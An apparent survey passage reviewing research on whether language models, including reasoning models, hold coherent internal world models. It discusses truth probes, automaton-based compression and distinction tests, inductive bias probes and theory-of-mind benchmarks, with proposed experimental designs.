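Bao and colleagues argue that the failure on negated sentences comes from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Because the same simple probes succeed on the more capable models, they conclude that the weaker models lack a consistent truth direction.

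That is plausible, but they count any AUC above 0.5 as a successful transfer, which is a low bar. Even a perfect AUC wouldn't show that the probabilities are coherent, because AUC depends only on their order. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.6 to every false one, whether affirmative or negated. Its AUC is 1.0, but the probabilities for each statement and its negation add to 1.5. The same limits apply to their finding that probes on Llama-3.1-8B transfer to statements joined by "and" or "or".

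Schouten and colleagues tested how truth directions respond to context. They gave Llama-2-7B a school science question, then some premises, then a proposed answer. For example, the premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there, and the proposed answer might be that New York's days are shortest in June. The table shows the results for logistic-regression probes at the most accurate layer for each kind of training.

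| Measure | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Average p of an answer, no premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average p after premises that support it | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Average p after premises that contradict it | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Effect of unrelated premises, relative to real ones | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Effect of random characters, relative to real premises | 1.04 | 0.52 |

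On average, the probabilities move in the right direction. But for the probe trained without premises, a string of random characters typically shifted the probability about as much as a relevant premise did. Irrelevant differences in the prompt could therefore cause a violation of the rules, so a tester needs to measure how large their effects are.

They also tested whether the model uses its judgement of premises when it judges conclusions. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the hidden states of premises towards "false". This lowered the probability of conclusions that followed from the premises, by about ten percentage points at most, and raised the probability of conclusions that the premises contradicted. The model's judgement of one statement thus partly determines its judgement of another, as coherence requires.

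Training after pretraining can change these judgements. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B responded much more than the base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect, at least in its later layers. This is another reason to include an instruction-tuned model in the comparison.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were correct, first on their own and then with 100 statements in the context that are neither true nor false in the real world. When the 100 statements were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, models often withdrew more than half of their earlier "true" judgements. They generally withdrew fewer when the statements were about familiar fictional places and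 things. These figures come from the models' answers, so they don't show whether the truth directions also moved.

### Reading whether an answer is right

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing truth directions in reasoning and non-reasoning models. It studied the answers that reasoning models reach and then reconsider during a trace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues split each trace where the model changed its approach, for instance at "wait" or "alternatively", and used another language model to extract and check the answer in each part. They then used a small probe, often linear, to predict from the hidden state of each part's last token whether the answer was right.

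For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic questions. On the logic questions, the probe trained on mathematics reached an AUC of only 0.63, and one trained on school arithmetic reached 0.56, so the signal isn't very uniform across subjects. The accuracy figures make the probes look better than they are. The mathematics probe was correct 80% of the time, but about 77% of the intermediate answers in its training data were correct, so always guessing "correct" might do nearly as well.

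The model also seems not to use this information fully. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues stopped the trace as soon as the probe was 85% confident in an answer, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

They then compared this reasoning model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the probe performed much worse on the non-reasoning model. They suggest that training on long traces may strengthen a model's ability to verify its answers. But the two setups also differ in other ways. The non-reasoning model gives one short solution per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's had 6,259. The reasoning model's hidden state also follows a longer text, which may include checks of the answer. They also tested the reasoning model on final answers only, but this removes neither difference.

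A better comparison would control for the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much this matters in a model that runs its text through the same layers several times. For responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt and response, and 0.515 for simple surface features. Another text-based method did about as well as the hidden states across questions. The hidden states were still predictive when the test compared two answers to the same question, which removes the influence of the question's difficulty. Running the same test on a matched pair of reasoning and non-reasoning models would be more informative than the existing comparison.

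Even a clear advantage for reasoning models would not show that their world models are more coherent, because a model could accurately represent that an answer is probably right and still represent two contradictory statements about the problem as true.

### Longer reasoning and coherent probabilities

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested coherence in seven current models, using the probabilities that they stated in their answers. The test relies on the law of total probability, which requires a direct estimate to match one built from separate cases:

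P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to infer from the records how reliable each source is. The correct probability that one source, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the direct estimate of the probability of closure should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model answers each question in a separate conversation.

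GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. They wrote about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 16,900 and came third. Potash also compared three wordings of the same question and found no sign that a model was more coherent on the wording that led it to reason longer. These results count against the idea that more reasoning produces more coherence. But all seven models reasoned before they answered, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning training itself and none about hidden states.

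### The missing comparison

No study that tests the logical coherence of hidden states in a matched pair has turned up so far, though one may exist. The ingredients are all available:

1. Use Qwen2.5-32B, its instruction-tuned version, ORZ-32B (trained by reinforcement learning alone) and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.
2. Take puzzles with a known solution, such as who lives in which house. For each, write simple statements, their negations, pairs joined by "and", and statements that follow from others, all in three wordings.
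3. For each model, train a truth probe on simple statements and their negations from one set of puzzles. Then freeze it and test it on new puzzles, with special attention to conjunction and implication, which its training didn't cover.
4. Place each statement after the puzzle and read the hidden state at the statement's last token, before any reasoning. Then repeat the test after giving all the models the same traces.

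The three wordings separate noise from lasting incoherence, as in Potash's test. In that test, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings.

The experimenter also has to prevent an uninformative probe from winning. One way is to pair each statement with the negation of an unrelated one and measure how much the error shrinks when the pairs match:

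coherence gain = average error for mismatched pairs − average error for matched pairs

If half the statements are true, a probe that assigns 0.9 to every true statement and 0.1 to every false one has an average error of 0.4 on mismatched pairs and 0 on matched ones, so its gain is 0.4. A probe that always assigns 0.5 has a gain of 0. Similar baselines would work for conjunction and implication.

If, before any reasoning, ORZ-32B had a larger gain than both Qwen2.5-32B and the instruction-tuned model, and its probe was no better at simple statements, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model's internal judgements more coherent. If the models differed only when each read its own trace, the difference would more likely come from the trace. The experimenter could then push the hidden state for one statement towards "false" and see whether the model also changes its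 answers about everything that follows from that statement.

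## Measuring the world model implied by a model's answers

Probing and steering require access to hidden states, which the developers of most leading models keep private. Other tests use only a model's answers, so they work on any model. They are based on the idea that if two descriptions lead to the same situation, a coherent model should allow the same things to happen after both.

### Finite automata

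These tests need a domain whose rules a program can apply exactly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses domains that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. The automaton has a finite list of states, a list of symbols, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. In Othello, the states are board positions and the symbols are moves. An illegal move leads to a "reject" state, from which no legal move can follow.

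A history s is the sequence of symbols so far, and many histories can lead to the same state q. The tests compare two sets of continuations:

- W(q) contains every continuation that the true rules allow from state q.
- M(s) contains every continuation that the model accepts after history s. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each symbol in it a probability above a threshold ε, such as 0.01.

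A model has recovered the automaton if M(s) equals W(q) for every history s and the state q that it leads to.

A model that is always right about which single symbols can come next recovers the whole automaton, but one that is right nearly all the time can still be far from recovering it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet on a board with 1,000 rows its move is legal in more than 99% of states, because the columns are rarely full.

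Different states can also allow the same moves for a long time. For one pair of boards in the paper, it takes at least four moves, and sometimes as many as 30, to reach a move that is legal on only one of them. A test of single moves would not distinguish these boards.

### The compression and distinction tests

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that any two states of an automaton without redundant states differ in at least one continuation. Vafa and colleagues build their tests on these differences. The boundary B_W(q₁, q₂) is the set of continuations that the rules allow from q₁ but not from q₂, where the difference appears only at the last symbol. The model's own boundary, B_M(s₁, s₂), is the same set with the model's acceptance in place of the true rules. Two measures compare the boundaries:

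recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

The vertical bars count the members of a set, ∩ keeps what two sets share, and \ removes the second set's members from the first. Recall is the share of real differences that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the same continuations are valid after both. Precision is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise. Recall is undefined because there are no real differences to find.

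The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall. A model needs to pass both the compression and distinction tests, because one that accepted everything would score perfectly on compression but have a distinction recall of 0.

### A puzzle with three seats

Suppose A, B and C sit in seats 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A state is the set of arrangements, out of six, that are consistent with the statements so far. "A is in seat 1" leaves ABC and ACB, while "B is in seat 2" leaves ABC and CBA. The table shows which further statements are possible after each statement.

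| Next statement | After "A is in seat 1" | After "B is in seat 2" |
|---|---|---|
| A is in seat 1 | Possible | Possible |
| B is in seat 2 | Possible | Possible |
| C is in seat 3 | Possible | Possible |
| C is in seat 2 | Possible | Impossible |
| B is in seat 3 | Possible | Impossible |
| A is in seat 3 | Impossible | Possible |
| C is in seat 1 | Impossible | Possible |

Among single statements of this form, only "C is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 3" are possible after the first and not after the second. Suppose a model gets "C is in seat 2" right in both cases but accepts "B is in seat 3" in both. It has found one of the two real differences, so its recall is 0.5. If it also wrongly rejects "C is in seat 3" after "B is in seat 2", its boundary contains one real difference and one false one, so its precision is also 0.5. The full boundary also includes longer continuations, such as "A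 is in seat 1" followed by "C is in seat 2".

For the compression test, one history could be "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and the other "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1". Both leave ABC as the only possible order, so "B is in seat 3" is impossible after either. A model fails if it accepts this statement after one history and rejects it after the other. If it accepts the statement after both, it passes even though both answers are wrong, because the test measures only whether the answers agree.

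### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence contained a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The map had 4,580 intersections, and each state consisted of the current intersection and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

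| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But in 90% of compression tests, it accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after another that led to the same intersection, with the same destination. A probe identified the current intersection from the model's hidden states in 91% of cases, so those states contained much more information about location than the model's predictions reflected.

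The compression test is strict, because disagreement on one of 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail. If a model agreed on 97.7% of continuations and its errors were independent, it would score 0.50. The result for random walks may therefore reflect fairly rare errors. Rare errors can't explain the result for shortest routes, where the score was already down to 0.14 with only 10 continuations.

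The results also depend on the threshold, ε. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.0001, the random-walk model's compression rose from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller sample, while its recall fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. They conclude that none of the models is coherent at any threshold they tried, but by these figures the random-walk model comes fairly close. The other two still scored below 0.4 on every measure.

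Low distinction recall in the models trained on shortest routes partly reflects their training data rather than a flawed world model. The data never included legal turns that waste time, so the models were not trained to give such turns much probability. The planning models trained on a solver's plans had the same problem.

The poor compression scores matter more, and detours show their practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely, always leaving a valid route to the destination. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The test routes average about 39 turns, so about 68% of routes would contain no detour at the 1% rate. Nearly every detour therefore seems to have ruined the route. The random-walk model still produced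 valid routes 93% of the time when they replaced half its turns.

Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, which agrees with the evidence that it represents the board internally. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, so variety in the training data seems to matter a great deal for coherence, even when the rules are the same.

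### Searching for a history that causes an error

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the threshold by looking for a sequence of legal moves after which the model's top choice is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 small transformers on chess games, and those with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. An opponent then played against each model, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

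This opponent forced most of the models into an illegal move in nearly every game. One model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in just under 40% of games, but in 86% when games began with 60 random moves. Its apparent grasp of the rules depended partly on the positions being similar to those in its training data.

This method catches illegal moves but misses legal moves that a model wrongly rules out. It is useful for reasoning models because it can work with final answers alone. The strongest opponent needs the model's probabilities, but an opponent that plays random legal moves does not. The random opponent still forced errors in 67% of games against a model trained on ten million random games.

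Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board state decoded by a linear probe and the moves these models make. But they probed the last layer, and editing the board representation in the last layers of Othello-GPT also had no effect, so probing the middle layers might give a different result.

### Language models on the seating puzzle

Vafa and colleagues gave the three-seat puzzle to eight language models. They measured accuracy on puzzles where the statements allowed only one arrangement, then ran the compression and distinction tests on states that could allow several.

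| Model | Accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but passed only 21% of compression tests. The paper is inconsistent about the best compression score, though this doesn't affect the general finding. The main text gives 0.40 as the upper limit for every model and the appendix gives 0.35 as the maximum, but the paper's table lists Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 0.53.

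But the contrast between 1.00 and 0.21 probably exaggerates the incoherence. To pass, a model had to give the same verdict after both histories on each of five statements. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score would mean that its verdicts matched on about 73% of statements. A model that judged 84% of statements correctly and made its errors at random would do just as well. It is harder to judge whether a statement is possible when several arrangements remain than when only one does, so some of GPT-4's failures may be ordinary mistakes. Separating these mistakes from incoherence would require reporting accuracy on the same questions that the compression test uses.

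All eight models predate reasoning training, but Vafa and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step before each answer. The low scores therefore show that writing out their reasoning didn't make these models coherent, at least without training in how to do so. The scores don't measure how coherent the models are when they answer without written reasoning.

### Adapting the tests to reasoning models

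Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the seating test on reasoning models. *RiddleBench* (2025) has the closest results, but it measures only accuracy. The best model it tested, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-oss-120B, answered 69.26% of all the riddles correctly, and every model struggled with seating arrangements. A common error was to place the first few people correctly and then break an early condition when placing a later person.

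Reasoning models make the original tests harder to run because the answer depends on the trace. To find the probability of a continuation x after a history s, one would have to add up every possible trace t:

P(x | s) = Σ P(t | s) × P(x | s, t)

Vafa and colleagues point out that this is infeasible for long continuations, which is why they asked the language models for verdicts. An adapted test for a matched pair could work like this:

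1. Write pairs of histories that leave the same arrangements open, and other pairs that leave different ones open. Use six seats, which give 720 arrangements, since a reasoning model could easily list all six arrangements of three people.
2. Ask whether a further statement is possible, in a separate conversation for each history, so that the model can't copy its earlier verdict.
3. Sample several traces for each question and take the majority verdict.
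4. Ask about the same history twice and measure how often the verdicts differ. Subtract this from the disagreement between different histories of the same state.
5. Repeat the test with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no".

The repetition in step 4 matters because traces vary from run to run. Suppose the choice of history has no effect and each verdict is right 90% of the time. Two verdicts still disagree 18% of the time, so the expected score, which is the chance of agreement on all five statements, is only 0.82⁵, or 0.37. Taking the majority of five independent traces cuts the error rate to about 0.9% and raises the expected score to 0.92. The result then describes the model together with the voting procedure, so both models in a pair need the same number of traces.

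*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) has suitable prompts for step 5. The model receives a sequence of letters, each followed by the 0 or 1 that a hidden three-state automaton produced, and has to predict the next number. One prompt requires only the answer, and another tells the model to reason first. Because both prompts use the same sequence, the difference in results shows what the written reasoning adds.

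One can also ask a model to write out its world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) does this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with reasoning switched off. Because names may differ, a program matches the states and actions in the model's version to those in a reference. It then compares the two versions for up to three steps from the start. Coverage measures how much of the reference the model reproduced, and precision measures how much of the model's version matches the reference. Repeating the test with reasoning switched on would show whether reasoning helps a model state the rules, but a model that states them correctly can still break them when it answers.

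All of these methods work best in closed domains. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that the compression and distinction tests don't suit open-ended tasks without a unique right answer. Two different replies to a request for advice may both be reasonable, so a difference isn't necessarily an error.

### The inductive bias probe

A model may give coherent answers on the task it was trained for but not use the same world model when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read hidden states. It looks at how a model generalises from a few examples:

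1. Give each state of the domain a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 histories with the labels of the states they lead to.
3. Record its predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

If the model generalises by state, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same prediction, whatever the labels. Histories that lead to different states should often get different ones. Two scores measure this:

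R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Random labels match half the time by chance, so the reported scores are rescaled to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. The table shows results for a walk along a line of five positions and for Othello. It compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a hidden state from one token to the next. "Untrained" networks started fine-tuning from random weights.

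| Network | Line, R | Line, D | Othello, R | Othello, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

The trained transformer's top move in Othello was legal 99.9% of the time, but training on the game didn't make it more likely to treat two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board. On the line task, training raised R considerably, but not to 0.5.

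The networks seem to group boards by their legal next moves. For pairs of different boards, the transformer's D was 0.458 when the two boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they didn't. This fits the training task, since predicting the next move requires only enough information about the board to find the legal moves.

This result and the near-perfect compression score for a similar network trained on random games can both be correct, because the tests measure different things. The compression test examines the predictions a network already makes, while this probe examines what the network relies on when it is fine-tuned. A network can compute the correct board and also keep information about the order of moves, and fine-tuning on 100 examples may draw on either.

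A low D is also weaker evidence than a low R. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share a label than any other two. A network that represents the board accurately might still make similar predictions for similar boards, and so get a low D, even though this would be sensible for most real questions about Othello. The earlier training did help with one such question. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without that training.

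The probe would work well on a matched pair of open-weight models. The fine-tuned models predict labels without writing a trace, so a higher R for the reasoning model would suggest a difference in the weights.

### Planetary orbits and three reasoning models

The best-known result from this work concerns gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as:

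F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the same program analysed predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, it found the right law all five times. The transformer could evidently predict orbits without representing the quantities that determine them in a form it could reuse.

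They also ran a small experiment on three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and an "outcome" for 10 of them. The outcomes were force magnitudes, but the models weren't told this. They could reason without a length limit before predicting all 450 outcomes. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to them were simpler than those fitted to the orbit transformer's predictions, but still wrong.

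The task is easy once you guess what the outcomes are. The masses stay the same within one solar system, so the outcome multiplied by r² should be constant. In the example prompt, this product is about 0.0212 for both outcomes shown. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 656, so the predicted outcome is 0.0212 / 656, or about 0.000032.

These models can state Newton's law, so their failure suggests that they either didn't recognise where it applied or didn't carry the calculation through. Writing 450 numbers is laborious, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It also included no non-reasoning models, so it can't show whether reasoning training helped. A better version would ask for only a few outcomes, compare matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, and tell the models in one condition that the outcomes are forces.

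### Automata in models trained to write intermediate steps

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for automata inside small transformers that write down each state. In the simplest of their three tasks, a state is a number from 0 to 59, and each input is a number added to the state, with the count returning to 0 after 59. If the state is 50 and the input is 20, the next state is 10. The hardest task also has 60 states but uses rearrangements of five objects instead of addition, so the order of the inputs matters.

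The models read all the inputs, then wrote the state after each one. They learned all three tasks almost perfectly, while transformers that did not write out the states failed on longer sequences. The models also succeeded on test sequences that mixed inputs from different subsets, even though each training sequence used inputs from only one subset. This rules out some shortcuts based on the inputs alone.

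To see how the models did this, Zhang, Du and colleagues recorded which MLP neurons were active just before the model wrote each state. They adapted the compression and distinction tests to these neurons. If N₁ and N₂ are the sets of active neurons for two prompts, the measures are:

compression = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|, for prompts that lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|, for prompts that lead to different states

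Both averages were close to 1 at every step. Each state had its own group of neurons, which became active whenever that state came next. Zhang, Du and colleagues conclude that the models had recovered the automaton.

The recovered structure is mainly the rule for a single step. The prompt already states the previous state, so the model only has to combine it with the next input. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 such combinations, and the neurons sort them into 60 groups. This is much easier than compressing two long histories that the model has to track internally. It also resembles one possibility for reasoning models, that the weights encode single steps while the text records the overall state.

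The experimenters also inserted errors into the written states, and the results support this reading. Accuracy fell to 1.7% when they changed the latest state but hardly fell when they changed an earlier one. The models relied on the text for the current state and had no effective way to detect that it was wrong.

Training on data that included false states raised accuracy with a false latest state to 89.6%. After this training, a probe could read the true previous state from the hidden states at that point. Blocking the last layer's access to the position before the false state made the right next state unreadable, so the model seems to have recovered the true state from its earlier internal work. Models trained on sequences with some written states left out also began to compute up to two states ahead internally. So how much of the state a model tracks in its hidden states depends partly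 on how reliable and complete its training traces are.

Unlike a real automaton, the learned one failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on. In one experiment, models trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs had an accuracy of 99% at length 20, 52.7% at length 23 and zero at length 30, while an LSTM remained perfect throughout. The same state also activated partly different neurons at different steps, so the learned rule may have depended partly on position.

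These models learned from traces that labeled every state correctly, except where the experimenters added noise or gaps. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't provide such labels, and traces from real reasoning models contain false starts, omissions and corrections. The experiments with noise suggest that training on imperfect traces could lead a model to keep an internal record of the state, but Zhang, Du and colleagues tested only GPT-2-style transformers on these artificial tasks.

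## Testing for shortcuts and false recall

A model that relies on a shortcut can look coherent as long as its problems resemble its training text. An experimenter can expose the shortcut by editing a problem so that the shortcut and the true rules of the situation give different answers. A related test is to check whether reasoning models invent fewer facts than non-reasoning models, even when they answer immediately. They should if rewards for right answers repair inconsistent beliefs.

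### Two kinds of edit

Psychologists use short stories to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In one story, Adu puts a flower in a chest and leaves the room, then Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he will look in the chest. A model could get this right by tracking what Adu has seen, or by taking the shortcut of always naming the first hiding place.

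| Edit | Right answer | Answer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chest | Chest |
| New names for the characters | Chest | Chest |
| An extra clause about the weather | Chest | Chest |
| Adu watches Lin move the flower | Suitcase | Chest |
| The chest and the suitcase are made of glass | Suitcase | Chest |

New names and weather don't matter, so a model whose answer changes depends on the wording. The last two edits change what Adu knows, so a model that still answers "chest" isn't tracking his knowledge. An experimenter needs both kinds of edit, because a model that always answers "chest" passes every test with irrelevant edits. Two measures cover them:

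unwanted changes = share of answers that change after an irrelevant edit − share that change when the same question is repeated

missed changes = share of answers that stay the same after an edit that should change them

The renaming test and the repeat test should both count only problems that the model solved in their original form. If new names change 14% of answers and asking the same problem again changes 9%, the names account for about 5 points. An edit can also make a story harder to read. A good control for that is to add a sentence of similar length that doesn't change the correct answer, such as "Adu watches Lin water the plants".

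Reasoning models can fail badly after irrelevant changes to a problem, as QwQ-32B did when the actions in Blocksworld were renamed. Most recent comparisons with non-reasoning models concern theory of mind.

### Robustness in theory-of-mind tasks

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports how several models did on standard psychological tests and 14 new questions. The new questions use seven kinds of alteration that had made GPT-3 fail simple theory-of-mind tasks. An answer scored 1 if it was right and well explained, and 0.5 if it came close or if the model later corrected itself. The table shows the average scores, with the two hardest alterations separated from the other five. One of these two makes the container transparent, and the other puts the object on top of something instead of inside it.

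| Model | Five alterations (10 questions) | Transparent container or object on top (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking off | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Claude, thinking on | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Claude scored perfectly on the standard false-belief stories with thinking on and off, but the two modes differed on the altered versions. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the experimenters asked why, it corrected itself.

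De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't add new forms of reasoning. The shoe-box example fits this conclusion well. But ten questions is a small sample, and the researchers leave a direct test with pass@k to future work. They also compare two modes of a hybrid model, which tests only the effect of the reasoning trace.

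The failures on the other four questions seem to come from a shortcut. In one trace, Claude listed every event in order, called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look where he had left the flower, although he could see it in its new place. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these questions by picturing the scene, which models can't easily do. Adding the sentence "Adu can see the flower from the door" would help decide between the two explanations. If models still gave the familiar answer, difficulty picturing the scene couldn't be the reason.

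De Haan and colleagues cite earlier benchmark results that suggest the same conclusion. The benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, contains questions about characters who hold a false belief because they missed a change, and about characters whose belief is true. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
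| Qwen2.5-72B (non-reasoning) | 39.0 | 75.5 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

A model that treated every story as a false-belief story would score near 100 on false-belief stories and near 0 on true-belief stories. With more effort, o3-mini moved a long way towards that pattern while its average stayed the same. It apparently became more inclined to see a false belief, but no better at telling when there was one. Extra effort did improve o1's accuracy on true beliefs. The reasoning models in the table have higher averages than the two non-reasoning models, but reporting only the false-belief scores would greatly exaggerate their advantage.

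Another benchmark, FANToM, gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation. On its strictest measure, o1-preview scored 44.4% and DeepSeek-R1 37.9%, against 11.1% for GPT-4o. De Haan and colleagues attribute the gap to greater consistency. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences in accuracy. If ten questions are independent, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all ten right 60% of the time, while a model with 80% accuracy will do so only 11% of the time. Two other reasoning models, o3-mini and a preview of QwQ-32B, scored below 2%.

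### A less favourable comparison

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for reasoning models on three other theory-of-mind benchmarks. HiToM tests reasoning about beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

| Models | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
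|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694 → 0.549 | 0.782 → 0.749 | 0.763 → 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 0.558 → 0.481 | 0.705 → 0.648 | 0.674 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 0.586 → 0.680 | 0.732 → 0.714 | 0.754 → 0.775 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 0.607 → 0.747 | 0.822 → 0.817 | 0.797 → 0.818 |

The researchers partly blame long reasoning, since DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they also limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,200 characters at about four characters per token. Many of these "collapses" may therefore be responses that were cut off before the answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose to 0.706 when the researchers stopped its thinking after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

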